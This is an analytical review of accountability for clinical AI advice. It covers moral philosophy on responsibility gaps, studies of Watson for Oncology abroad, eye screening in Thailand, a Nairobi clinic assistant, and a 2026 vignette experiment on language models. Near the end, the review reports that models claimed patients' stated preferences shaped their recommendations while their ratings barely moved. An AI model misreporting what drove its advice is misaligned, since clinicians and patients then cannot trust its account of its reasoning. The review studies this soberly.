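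*Beyond the Algorithm* (Mussie, 2026) makes a similar argument about African clinics and calls the process "relational displacement". Clinicians keep the formal power to accept or reject advice, but the authority to define good judgment moves away from the local relationships in which care takes place. Many of the tools come from companies elsewhere, which may have trained them on foreign data and tested them by foreign criteria. People far away then decide how much risk is acceptable and which outcomes matter, while the local clinic has to explain any bad result to the family.

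Mussie thinks these clinicians may be sensible to rely on the tool in a crowded clinic where nobody has time to give a second opinion, though doing so is ethically risky. He fears that clinicians who do this for long enough will start to doubt their own judgment even when it is better than the tool's. The paper is conceptual, so it gives a reason to look for this effect but doesn't measure how common it is.

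### The widow's referral

In Mussie's main example, a rural clinic uses software to decide which patients to send first to a distant hospital. An older widow has a moderate risk score, so the software gives her a lower priority. The clinician knows that her only caregiver is available for a limited time, that the trip will take family negotiation and financial sacrifice, and that if she doesn't go now she may never go. Postponing her referral is medically defensible, but Mussie thinks it would leave "moral residue", an obligation that remains unmet even after a justified decision. In his view, the fault is the omission of morally relevant facts, not a technical error.

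Some invented numbers show that the example could involve either of two problems. Suppose the clinic can send one patient now and another in three months, and must decide whether the widow or a man whose adult sons can drive him at any time goes first. Each has a 10% risk of serious decline if the hospital treats them now. If treatment starts in three months, the risk is 15% for the widow and 25% for the man. If the widow never reaches the hospital, her risk is 40%. How much waiting raises her risk depends on the chance that she will still be able to travel. If that chance is 20%, her risk is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 40% = 35%, 25 points higher than if she goes now.

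| Chance that the widow can travel in three months | Her risk if she waits | Risk that waiting adds for her | Risk that waiting adds for the man | Who should go first to prevent the most decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (as the software assumes) | 15% | 5 points | 15 points | The man |
| 20% | 35% | 25 points | 15 points | The widow |
| 70% | 22.5% | 12.5 points | 15 points | The man |

If her real chance is 20%, the software has failed by its own standard. It was meant to prevent decline, and it would have ranked her first if someone had been able to enter the date her caregiver leaves. This can happen even when everyone shares the same values. If her chance is 70%, the software would still rank the man first even with complete information. But people in the village may think that someone who might never get another chance should go before someone who certainly will, even if this causes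 slightly more illness overall. That would be norm mismatch, which adding a field to the form would not fix.

Mussie says that delay could make it practically impossible for the widow to get to the hospital later, so his example is closer to the 20% case and is weaker evidence of a clash of values than it first appears. The difference also affects accountability. A clinician who knows that the caregiver is leaving, and postpones the referral anyway because the software recommended it, has made an ordinary mistake for which the family can fairly blame him. In the 70% case he may not realise that there is anything to decide, because the priority list he sees doesn't show that the program ranks patients by total illness prevented and gives no weight to a last chance.

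### Who is in a position to notice

The widow's clinician could see what was wrong with the advice because he knew her circumstances. This complicates the argument, because when a tool is used in a new country, the clinicians there often grew up with the local norms and can spot advice that violates them. The danger may be greater when a tool is used in the country where it was developed, but the patient has moved there from elsewhere.

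Suppose a woman from the second kidney town goes to live with her son in the first, where people think any added week is worth having. The program recommends dialysis. Her new doctor and the nurses think this is obviously right, so it doesn't occur to them to ask whether she would rather be at home. The program's weighting matches their norms but not hers. A member of a minority whose doctor comes from the majority may be in this position for years, even if no software was imported from another community.

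A doctor in the woman's old town would be more likely to see the problem but less able to have it fixed. Mussie points out that institutions that import a model often have little capacity to audit, change or contest it. The doctor in her new town may well share a language and a regulator with the developer, so he could complain if he noticed the problem, but he is less likely to notice it. The woman is probably worse off with him, because a doctor who notices a problem can overrule the program for one patient, whatever the developer does.

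Local doctors aren't a perfect safeguard, though. At the hospital in Jeddah, health professionals were far less likely than patients and relatives to accept withholding information at a family member's request. A doctor from the same city as her patients may have learned different norms at medical school.

The first step of the argument therefore needs correcting to focus on whether the people who set the weighting share the patient's priorities. Nationality is only a rough guide to that. These people are not always the developers. If a developer supplies only a probability and the hospital chooses the treatment threshold, a hospital manager should be able to give the missing reasons. However, the manager may have none if the hospital simply kept the software's default threshold.

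### Is any responsibility missing?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but aren't very concerned, and those who think we should be concerned. Tigard (2021), one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Giubilini explains how this view applies to medicine. A doctor who uses an opaque tool has chosen to do so, and should have considered its opacity first. Doctors' own decisions can be opaque too, and we still hold them responsible. If the tool makes a mistake, the doctor can say that it diagnoses better than she does and that using it was in the patient's interest.

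That is a good answer to a patient whose skin cancer the software missed, but a poor one to the woman on dialysis, because her program made no mistake and "better" in her case meant "better at prolonging life". Giubilini reports an objection from Lang and colleagues, who say that a doctor can't defend herself by appealing to the best standard of care when the question is whether that standard is good enough. He finds it hard to see what more a doctor could do for a diagnosis than use the most accurate method available. In the dialysis case, the doctor could do more by finding out how the patient feels about spending her last months on a ward.

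Giubilini argues that each side of the debate over whether gaps exist takes a view about what doctors were responsible for before AI. He doesn't try to settle the debate. If a doctor's responsibility is to account for the harm she causes, with or without fault, then AI leaves that responsibility intact. Anyone who still sees a gap must have some further duty in mind, and Giubilini suggests a duty to guarantee a minimum level of diagnostic accuracy. Where norms differ between communities, another candidate is the duty to recommend what is best for the patient given her own values. Muralidharan and colleagues, who invented Alice and Bob, clearly think doctors have this duty.

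Not every medical profession recognises a duty to fit treatment to the patient's values, and Giubilini makes accountability depend on what the profession and the law require. In one of his examples, a doctor refuses a woman a late abortion to which she has no legal right. Some people will think he acted wrongly, but he owes her no professional account if neither the law nor his profession expected him to perform the abortion. By the same reasoning, a program could give the same advice to similar patients in two countries and leave an accountability gap in only one. Where doctors have never had to fit treatment to the patient's values, a program that disregards those values leaves no professional duty unmet. The patient may still have a moral complaint, but it would be about the profession.

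Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, is less willing to let professional codes decide. To explain why his blameless lorry driver owes the dead child's parents an answer, he borrows John Gardner's idea that a reason we have failed to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can't bring the child back, so the next best thing is to face the parents, acknowledge his part and tell them what care he took. It would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

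Kiener admits that most philosophers don't count this as real moral responsibility. He claims to have the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, not a proof that they are wrong. If he is right, AI makes too many people responsible rather than too few. When a driverless car kills someone, the engineers, the testers, the people who designed the display and the person in the car may all have contributed to the death. The dialysis program involves a similar range of people.

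This abundance might not help the daughter much. Kiener thinks the driver's answer can be brief: he did his best, and the failure was beyond his control. The developer, the hospital and the doctor could each tell her something like that, and she would have learned nothing. But Kiener also says that answering for an action means giving one's reasons for it and explaining the good one saw in it. The good her mother's doctor saw in dialysis was a longer life. If he says so, the daughter can reply that her mother didn't want a longer life on dialysis. He must then either defend putting survival first or admit that he never thought about it. Admitting it may be decent, and he can also apologise, but neither would justify the treatment.

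*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) denies that there are responsibility gaps, arguing that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. A company that sold the dialysis program to the second town without finding out how people there wanted to spend their last months may simply have been careless. If it did ask, and had good reason to believe the answers, perhaps nobody is to blame. In either case the daughter still doesn't have her explanation, so an answerability gap may remain even if there is no gap in blame.

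Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but thinks we needn't be too concerned about them. According to *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025), he holds that gaps arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and that people still have an incentive to take care because anyone careless is still blameworthy. Champagne replies that "responsibility gap" already means something bad, just as "calamity" does, so nobody can consistently accept that gaps exist without being concerned about them. This argument is mostly about the meaning of a term. It also doesn't apply to the clinic, because Champagne thinks only machines with something like free will produce responsibility gaps, and hospital software doesn't have that.

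Königs's point about incentives may well hold for blame, but a lack of explanations can do damage even when everyone has been careful. If every complaint about weeks on the ward ends with a doctor's apology, the developer never learns that the weighting was wrong for that town, and the next version of the program will have the same weighting.

### Guidelines came first

Clinicians followed guidelines, scoring systems and protocols from elsewhere long before they had AI, and these also reflect the priorities of the people who wrote them. A doctor who tells a patient "that's what the guideline says" is no more helpful than one who points to an AI recommendation. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues more generally that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

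Mussie agrees that AI hasn't created an entirely new problem, but names four features that can make the problem worse. Clinicians often can't interpret the statistical patterns behind the advice, the training data may represent African patients poorly, one system can spread the same assumptions across many hospitals, and people tend to regard its output as objective. When the problem is one of values, not all of these features distinguish AI from guidelines. Unrepresentative data mainly affect the accuracy of predictions rather than the values behind a recommendation. An international guideline can spread its assumptions just as widely as software, and doctors may defer to it just as much.

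The difficulty of seeing the AI's reasoning is a more plausible cause of the gap. The traditional rule in sepsis was to keep blood pressure above a stated number. A doctor who thought that number was wrong for her patient could say so, and her colleagues would know exactly what she was departing from. The AI Clinician recommends a dose without aiming for a blood pressure target, so she can disagree with the dose but has little idea which part of the reasoning she disagrees with.

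A guideline is also written for patients in general, so people expect doctors to adapt it. In interviews that Mussie cites from his own earlier research, health workers in Ethiopia who treated drug-resistant tuberculosis said they adjusted treatment protocols to fit their patients' circumstances. A program that has processed 48 facts about a patient seems to have already adapted its recommendation to that patient. A doctor who overrides it can appear to be ignoring an individual assessment, although hers may be the only one that takes the patient's wishes into account. Habli and colleagues describe the AI Clinician's data as vital signs and laboratory results, which can't show how much treatment a patient would be willing to endure.

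Some guidelines also leave out how their authors weighed survival against discomfort, and a program that displayed its weighting plainly would give a doctor more information than those guidelines do. The argument for an accountability gap therefore applies to any advice with hidden priorities, though they are hardest to find in AI recommendations.

### When the community silences the patient

A patient may need protection from her community's norms, which the argument so far has treated as something a tool ought to respect. If the software puts the widow at the top of the list, her late husband's brothers may say that the bus fare would be better spent on a nephew's school fees. People in her village expect the men of the family to decide, and she may say nothing. A clinician who respects that norm will leave her at home, and the imported recommendation may be the best argument anyone has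 for sending her.

Mussie recognises this danger. He draws on Ubuntu, a family of African moral views that ground personhood in relations with others, and acknowledges critics who say that some versions romanticise the community and hide its inequalities of power. Families can support a patient, but they can also press her to conform or keep her wishes from being heard. He replies that relationships deserve moral weight to the extent that they respect the patient, let her take part and leave her free to disagree.

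This seems right, but it weakens the case against imported tools. If relationships count only on those conditions, a clash between a recommendation and local norms doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong. The clinician has to find out what the widow herself wants, if necessary without her brothers-in-law in the room. He may owe them an explanation if he sends her, but he doesn't need their agreement. If he keeps her at home because "that is how families do things here", he has given her no better reason than "that is what the computer recommended", since neither explains why the decision is right for her.

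The widow might sincerely prefer her brothers-in-law to decide. But if the clinician assumed this because of where she lives, instead of asking her, the clinician can't tell anyone who later questions the decision that she said so.

### Where the literature places responsibility

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of these tools in use, published between January 2015 and October 2025, and found that only 27 raised the ethics of accountability. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible. Two pointed out that influence over decisions was increasingly spread among vendors, developers, installers and workflow designers. Strong and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between responsibility and control, which is close to what Mussie fears for African clinics.

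The count of thirteen papers to two doesn't settle who ought to answer to patients. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discussed accountability and safety but rarely tested them. Some papers in the review argued for leaving responsibility with the clinician because AI isn't yet reliable or explainable enough. That is a sensible reason to keep a doctor in charge, but it is also a reason to doubt that the patient will get an explanation, because the doctor can tell her less about a recommendation that is less explainable.

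These studies would also have had trouble detecting norm mismatch. Most (88) concerned diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer to compare with, and only 26 concerned choosing or planning treatment. Four of those 26 judged the AI by patient outcomes. Strong and colleagues list outcomes for the four that include deaths, asthma attacks, blood loss and days in hospital, but not whether patients got the care they wanted. A program that gave the woman on dialysis a few more weeks of life would have counted as a success on survival even if she had not wanted them.

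## Studies of deployed systems: tools used away from where they were built

Doctors at a single New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, trained IBM's Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments, and researchers have repeatedly tested it abroad. A systematic review from July 2026, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of the program from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. Researchers mostly measured how often its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

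### The rise and end of Watson for Oncology

IBM started selling its Watson cancer program around 2014. By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, but only two American hospitals had adopted it, according to an investigation by the health news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. IBM had never tested the program in a clinical trial, which a former IBM executive defended by saying that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either.

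Sales abroad grew anyway. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) reports that IBM claimed on its website by 2018 that more than 150 hospitals in 11 countries used the program. IBM no longer sells it. In January 2022 the company agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

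### Whose judgement the ranking carried

A doctor or nurse entered the patient's details, such as age, cancer stage, mutations and earlier treatment. Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange or yellow) and "not recommended" (red), and displayed published studies that supported each option. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) notes that the scoring method behind the ranking was confidential.

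STAT found that Watson's ranking of treatments came entirely from the New York doctors, who told the program which treatment to recommend for which kind of patient. IBM's marketing had given the impression that the ranking came from millions of pages of medical literature. The doctors also trained the program on real cases from their hospital, but from these it learned which treatments they had preferred rather than which patients had lived longer. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes Watson as ranking treatments by length of life, which makes the goal sound more definite than it was. The doctors may well have cared most about survival, but a hospital abroad couldn't look up how they had weighed it against anything else.

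STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors train the program on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend for a tumour that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist complained that they had no good evidence for putting anything in green. They carried on through one scenario after another, and in many of them the right answer depended on what the patient wanted. A patient in Seoul would see only the colour they settled on. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that its vast experience was the next best thing to a clinical trial.

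Doctors abroad could be unable to explain Watson's recommendation to a patient even after looking for a reason. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said Watson sometimes recommended taxanes, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had. The study Watson displayed in support was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, so it didn't explain the recommendation. In Florida, a doctor told patients that Watson was like a worldwide consultation. He seems to have believed this, but the recommendations reflected the views of a few dozen people in Manhattan, and his patients had no way to know that.

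The local doctors still made the final decision. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, a team of specialists ranked the treatment options for patients with bowel cancer independently of Watson. Kim and colleagues report that the team then explained both rankings to the patient and gave its reasons for the final choice. This is a good way for the team to be accountable to the patient, at least for its own ranking. But the doctor who ran the hospital's Watson programme told STAT that patients sat in a room with five doctors and Watson's screen. He said a senior doctor who kept pushing for a different treatment despite the data on the screen would be humiliated. He thought this was an improvement, because junior doctors could now challenge their elders. The same pressure could also make it harder for doctors to depart from Watson's advice for a reason that wasn't on the screen.

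### How often local doctors agreed

The best-known figures on how often IBM's Watson for Oncology agrees with doctors come from a 2017 cancer conference. Fierce Biotech reported agreement of up to 96% at Manipal in India, with lower rates in Thailand and South Korea. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* gives case numbers for India and for stomach cancer in South Korea, and IBM specified that the South Korean colon cancer figure was for high-risk cases. Fuller journal papers followed. Kim and colleagues studied bowel cancer, and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covered stomach cancer at the same hospital. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) covered lung cancer in Changsha, and *Concordance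 Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) covered bowel cancer in Wenzhou.

| Hospital | Cancer | Cases | Concordance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India | Lung | 112 | 96.4% | Business Insider |
| Manipal, India | Colon | 126 | 81% | Business Insider |
| Manipal, India | Rectal | 124 | 92.7% | Business Insider |
| Bumrungrad, Thailand | Bowel, lung, breast and stomach | 211 | 83% (from 76% for breast to 91% for lung) | Choi and colleagues |
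| Gil, South Korea (2017 conference) | High-risk colon | – | 73% | IBM |
| Gil, South Korea (2017 conference) | Stomach | 185 | 49% | Business Insider |
| Gil, South Korea (2019 paper) | Advanced stomach | 65 | 41.5% counting green only; 87.7% counting "for consideration" too | Choi and colleagues |
| Gil, South Korea (2019 paper) | Bowel | 69 | 46.4% counting green only; 87.0% counting "for consideration" too | Kim and colleagues |
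| Second Xiangya, China | Lung | 149 | 42.3% counting green only; 65.8% counting "for consideration" too | Liu and colleagues |
| Wenzhou, China | Bowel | 175 | 66.9% | Mao and colleagues |

Measured agreement depends as much on how agreement is defined as on the country. At Gil, the team's choice for stomach cancer was in Watson's green group for 27 of the 65 patients, and in either the green or the middle group for 57. The same results could therefore be presented as evidence of success or of failure.

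The agreement rates also leave out some patients. In Changsha, Watson gave no advice for 33 of the 182 lung cancer patients because it didn't support cases like theirs. If those patients are counted, Watson offered the doctors' choice for 98 of 182, or 54%. A breast cancer study at Manipal reported 93% agreement, but it excluded many patients and calculated agreement twice, letting the oncologists change their preferred treatment in between. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) quotes those criticisms from the informatics researcher Enrico Coiera.

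### Why the doctors disagreed

Two of the papers include counts of the reasons for departing from Watson's advice. The table groups patients by reason, covering the 38 at Gil whose stomach cancer treatment wasn't in Watson's green group and the 51 in Changsha whose lung cancer treatment was in neither of its two favourable groups. The last column shows which reasons could involve norm mismatch, rather than inaccurate predictions or unavailable treatment.

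| Reason | Gil, stomach (38) | Changsha, lung (51) | Norm mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different standard treatment or guideline | 30 | 34 | Possibly, if it rests on a different view of side effects |
| Drug supply and use of local drugs | Not counted separately | 7 | No |
| Cost and insurance | 3 | Some of the remaining 10 | Mostly no |
| Patient preference | 3 (wanted to join a clinical trial) | Some of the remaining 10 | Possibly |
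| Medical history that Watson ignored | 2 | Some of the remaining 10 | No |

The counts are rough. Choi and colleagues attribute 11 of the disagreements to patients with HER2-positive tumours, but list only nine such patients in the whole study. They also say Korean national insurance didn't cover the drug combinations Watson recommended for these patients, so some of the 30 may belong under cost.

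Drug supply and cost are fairly easy to classify. In Changsha, doctors used two drugs developed in China instead of the equivalents Watson listed, and Liu and colleagues cite studies in which the Chinese drugs worked equally well. Three patients at Gil refused an expensive drug that their insurance didn't cover, and most would presumably have taken it if it had been free. The clearest case of missing medical history was a patient in Changsha with both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson's standard treatment might have spread the tuberculosis and killed the patient quickly, which would be a bad outcome whatever the patient's or doctor's values.

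The largest group, 34 of the Changsha cases, is much harder to classify. Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy at the same time, while the doctors gave one after the other. Liu and colleagues explain that Chinese patients usually have a weaker physique and often can't tolerate both at once. If that is true, Watson's advice was inaccurate for these patients. But "can't tolerate" may also mean that local doctors don't think a better chance of survival justifies the suffering, which would be a norm mismatch. A hospital director in Taiwan told STAT that his patients often received lower doses than Americans to minimise side effects, and either explanation could account for this. Neither he nor Liu and colleagues offer measurements that would distinguish between the two explanations.

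Guidelines explain less of the disagreement than they seem to. Kim and colleagues found that the team at Gil followed the American guideline for bowel cancer in 97.1% of cases, but chose one of Watson's green options in only 46.4%. The guideline allows several treatments, which the New York and Korean doctors ranked differently. Some of Watson's rankings were more cautious. For example, it didn't recommend the drug oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because of the risk of nerve damage, but a 72-year-old might accept numb fingers for a better chance of survival.

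Keikes and colleagues compared Watson's advice with two guidelines that differ, one Dutch and one American. They invented 190 patients who had had surgery for colon cancer, covering every route through the Dutch guideline, and entered them into Watson. In 69 cases (36%), Watson recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline didn't support. The American guideline supported chemotherapy in every case where Watson recommended it. The 36% isn't an estimate for real patients, because the study counted rare types of patient as much as common ones. Chemotherapy after surgery makes many people ill to prevent the cancer from returning in a few, so two committees that read the same trials could set different thresholds for treatment. The committees could also have read different trials, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

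In Copenhagen the dispute was openly about evidence. Rigshospitalet tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. Watson's advice matched Danish practice for about a third, was similar for another third and was completely different for the rest. Doctors there told Tupasela and Di Nucci that Watson relied on American studies they would discard, and that they trusted Nordic research more because it drew on registries of the whole population. Better research could in principle settle this disagreement about which studies to believe. The hospital decided not to buy the program.

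The 2026 review found lower concordance in advanced disease generally. In a breast cancer study that The ASCO Post covered, Watson matched the doctors nearly 80% of the time when the cancer hadn't spread and 45% when it had. Clashes of values could help explain this, because cure is rare in advanced cancer and treatment can take up much of the time a patient has left. But patients with advanced disease also tend to have complicated histories and fewer good trials to guide their treatment. In Changsha the pattern was reversed, with agreement of 89% at stage IV and 42% at stage III, where doctors had to choose between simultaneous and successive treatment.

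Norm mismatch could account for anywhere from 8% to 87% of the 38 disagreements at Gil, and the studies can't narrow this range. The low figure counts only the three patients who wanted to join a trial, because no other patients' preferences appear in the count. The high figure, 33 of 38, assumes that every difference in standard treatment also concealed a different view of side effects. The studies also have no category for disagreements about who should decide, so a family's request for gentler treatment on the patient's behalf would not appear in the data.

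### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose local doctors choose the best treatment for 70 of every 100 patients. A perfect program would agree with them 70% of the time, while a program that copied all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time and look far better in a concordance study.

Tupasela and Di Nucci make this point with four scenarios. Watson and the doctors may agree and be right, or agree and be wrong, in which case both the doctors and IBM gain false confidence. If they disagree, either side may be right. A concordance rate doesn't show whether they are right when they agree, or which side is right when they disagree. Local practice can be wrong or out of date. *Physicians’ Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani, 2022), a review funded by IBM, describes a team in India that changed its recommendations for 136 of 1,000 patients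 after seeing Watson's information. In 55% of those cases, the reason was recent evidence about newer treatments.

The highest concordance with Watson may have been at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to the manager of the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, the hospital's majority owner. They used a version that Bumrungrad had adapted, so the recommendations for patients in Ulaanbaatar reflected the preferences of New York doctors as amended in Bangkok. This may have been much better than treatment by a generalist with little cancer training. But the agreement only shows that the doctors did what the program recommended, and it is hard to see who at the hospital could have explained to a patient why one treatment was better for her than another.

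Tupasela and Di Nucci would prefer evidence from patients' long-term outcomes. That evidence would let people agree on whether a mistake was made, as long as everyone defines a mistake the same way. In their scenarios, the best treatment is the one with the best survival, although they also criticise Watson for ignoring patients' preferences.

Concordance is also a weak measure of fit with local norms, because it compares the program with doctors and leaves out patients. If doctors in Bangalore and New York had similar training and both put survival first, they would agree about nearly everything, even though some of their patients might want something else. Manipal's 96% concordance for lung cancer is therefore compatible with any level of mismatch between the hospital's norms and those of the people it treats.

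Mao and colleagues compared survival between patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice and those whose treatment didn't. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because doctors are more likely to depart from a standard treatment when the patient has other serious problems, which also affect how long the patient lives.

### Judging without knowing who chose

Doctors may reject a recommendation partly because it came from a computer, so Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) hid the source in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. They paired the treatment each patient received at Bumrungrad in 2017 and 2018 with Watson's green option. Four of the hospital's cancer specialists then rated the pairs that differed, without knowing which treatment Watson had recommended. The study left out cases where Watson's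 options weren't available in Thailand, so drug supply can't explain the results.

Of the 313 pairs, 166 were identical. In another 53, the panel found both treatments acceptable, preferring Watson's in 18 and the doctor's in 14. In the remaining 94, it rejected only Watson's in 47, only the doctor's in 19 and both in 28. The paper's headline figure of 70% for Watson's acceptable options leaves out the 19 pairs in which only Watson's option was acceptable. Adding them gives 238 of 313, or 76%, compared with 85% for the doctors.

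This is better evidence than a simple concordance rate. It shows that in about one case in seven, the hospital's doctors made choices that their own senior colleagues would reject, though some of these choices had become outdated by the time the panel met in 2019. IBM funded the study and employed several of its authors, but the blinding gives some protection against bias towards Watson.

Blinding doesn't protect against local habits, though, because the panel defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practice. In one of the paper's examples, a 70-year-old with stage IV lung cancer had received palliative radiotherapy, while Watson recommended chemotherapy with an additional drug. The panel judged the doctor's choice unacceptable because the patient "should receive chemotherapy". The paper doesn't give the doctor's reason. The doctor may have made a mistake, or the patient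 may have heard what chemotherapy would involve and refused it. If the patient did refuse, the study counted respecting the patient's wishes as an error and Watson's advice as the correction.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening program had a simpler task than Watson, which was to grade photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. This damage can lead to blindness, much of which early treatment can prevent. Thai nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. The program graded the pictures while the patient was still at the clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in two provinces in 2018 and 2019.

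The program rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs from the first six months as too poor to grade, often because the clinic had no properly darkened room. The trial's rules required nurses to refer these patients to a specialist as well. Some faced a long journey and a day without pay because of a blurred photograph that the nurse thought she could read herself.

Nurses at some clinics responded by discouraging patients from joining the trial. One nurse estimated that 40% to 50% of patients declined because they thought they would have to go to the hospital. She said patients asked whether the program would take up more of their time, not how accurate it was.

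This is mostly a problem of availability, as it was for the widow whose trip to hospital depended on her caregiver. Few people would object to a referral if the specialist worked nearby. But someone still had to weigh a day's wages against an early warning of blindness, and the rules had settled that trade-off for all patients in advance. Nurses and patients still made the final decisions, with nurses choosing whom to encourage and patients choosing whether to take part and travel. A nurse who talked a patient out of screening to spare her the journey may have judged her situation correctly. But if the patient later lost her sight, the nurse would owe her an explanation for advice that appears in no record. The study is good evidence of how the burden of referral changed the use of an AI tool, but its account of patients' wishes comes mostly from staff.

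### A language-model assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, put more effort into adapting its tool to local conditions. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. Penda's instructions to the model included Kenyan guidelines, the clinics' own protocols and information about local diseases. The assistant shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. A clinician has to look at a red alert before continuing, but can then keep the original plan.

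*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the assistant with colleagues who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of more than 5,000 visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper. Penda and the health organisation PATH then started a randomised trial to test whether the assistant improves patients' health.

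AI Consult leaves clinicians better able to answer for their decisions than Watson did. The clinician writes a plan before seeing any objection, so there is always a human reason to refer back to. The objection is also in words that the clinician can check against a Kenyan guideline, whereas a doctor in Seoul who disagreed with Watson's colour ratings had nothing comparable to check.

The local adaptation mainly deals with accuracy and availability. Guidelines and disease rates help the model flag malaria when appropriate and avoid recommending tests the clinic can't do. They don't cover whether a particular mother would rather treat her child at home than lose another day's pay on a follow-up visit. The physicians who reviewed the notes looked for clinical errors, and nobody measured whether the plans fitted what patients or their families wanted. If a clinician had left out a recommended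 test because the patient didn't want it, without recording why, the reviewers could easily have counted the omission as a mistake.

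## Experiments on language models: whose values their clinical advice follows

The reviewers in Nairobi had only the clinicians' notes, but in a vignette experiment the researcher writes the case and so knows what the patient wants. She can give a language model the same case twice, changing only whether the patient would rather live longer or avoid side effects. If the advice changes more than it does when she repeats the same question, the patient's preference probably caused the change. If the advice doesn't change, either the preference had no influence or the medical facts outweighed it. Other experiments keep the patient the same and have the model choose between two reasonable treatments that favour different values, which shows which value took priority.

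### When a patient states a wish

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received 13 versions of each case, for a total of 104 trials. One version stated no preference, and each of the other 12 added a sentence in which the patient expressed one. The models had to recommend a course of care, rate it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive), and report whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation.

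Two of the added sentences expressed opposite preferences. In one, the patient cared more about quality of life than length of life and wanted fewer burdensome side effects. In the other, the patient wanted to live as long as possible, even with a heavy burden of treatment. Basu reports each change in the rating as a fraction of four points, the largest change the scale allows. Adding the first sentence changed GPT-5.2's average rating by 0.25, or one point, lowering it from 3.5 to 2.5. The table converts the other figures in the same way.

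| Model | No stated preference | Patient puts quality of life first | Patient puts length of life first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 1 | 4 (one case only) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Whenever the patient expressed a preference, all four models reported acknowledging it, and they nearly always reported that it had influenced the recommendation. But across all 12 preferences, the ratings changed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the possible change. (The paper also gives this as 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its own index.) Basu concludes that the models refer to patients' preferences without adjusting their recommendations in proportion. For example, Gemini reported that the preference of the patient who put quality of life first had influenced its advice, but its rating stayed at 2.

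A rating of 2 can only fall by one point, though, so Gemini may already have been recommending fairly gentle care. GPT-5.2's rating could fall further, but even for the patient who wanted fewer side effects, it was higher than the ratings Claude and Gemini gave when the patient had expressed no wish. Every model's ratings did change with the patient's wishes, differing by between 1.5 and 3 points for the two opposite wishes.

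It is also unclear how far the ratings should have moved. Chest discomfort can be a sign of a heart attack, and someone who cares most about comfort may still want a doctor to rule that out. Basu didn't expect four of the 12 preferences, such as how many options the patient wanted to hear about, to affect aggressiveness, and including them probably lowers the average. The models produced the ratings themselves, and no clinician checked them.

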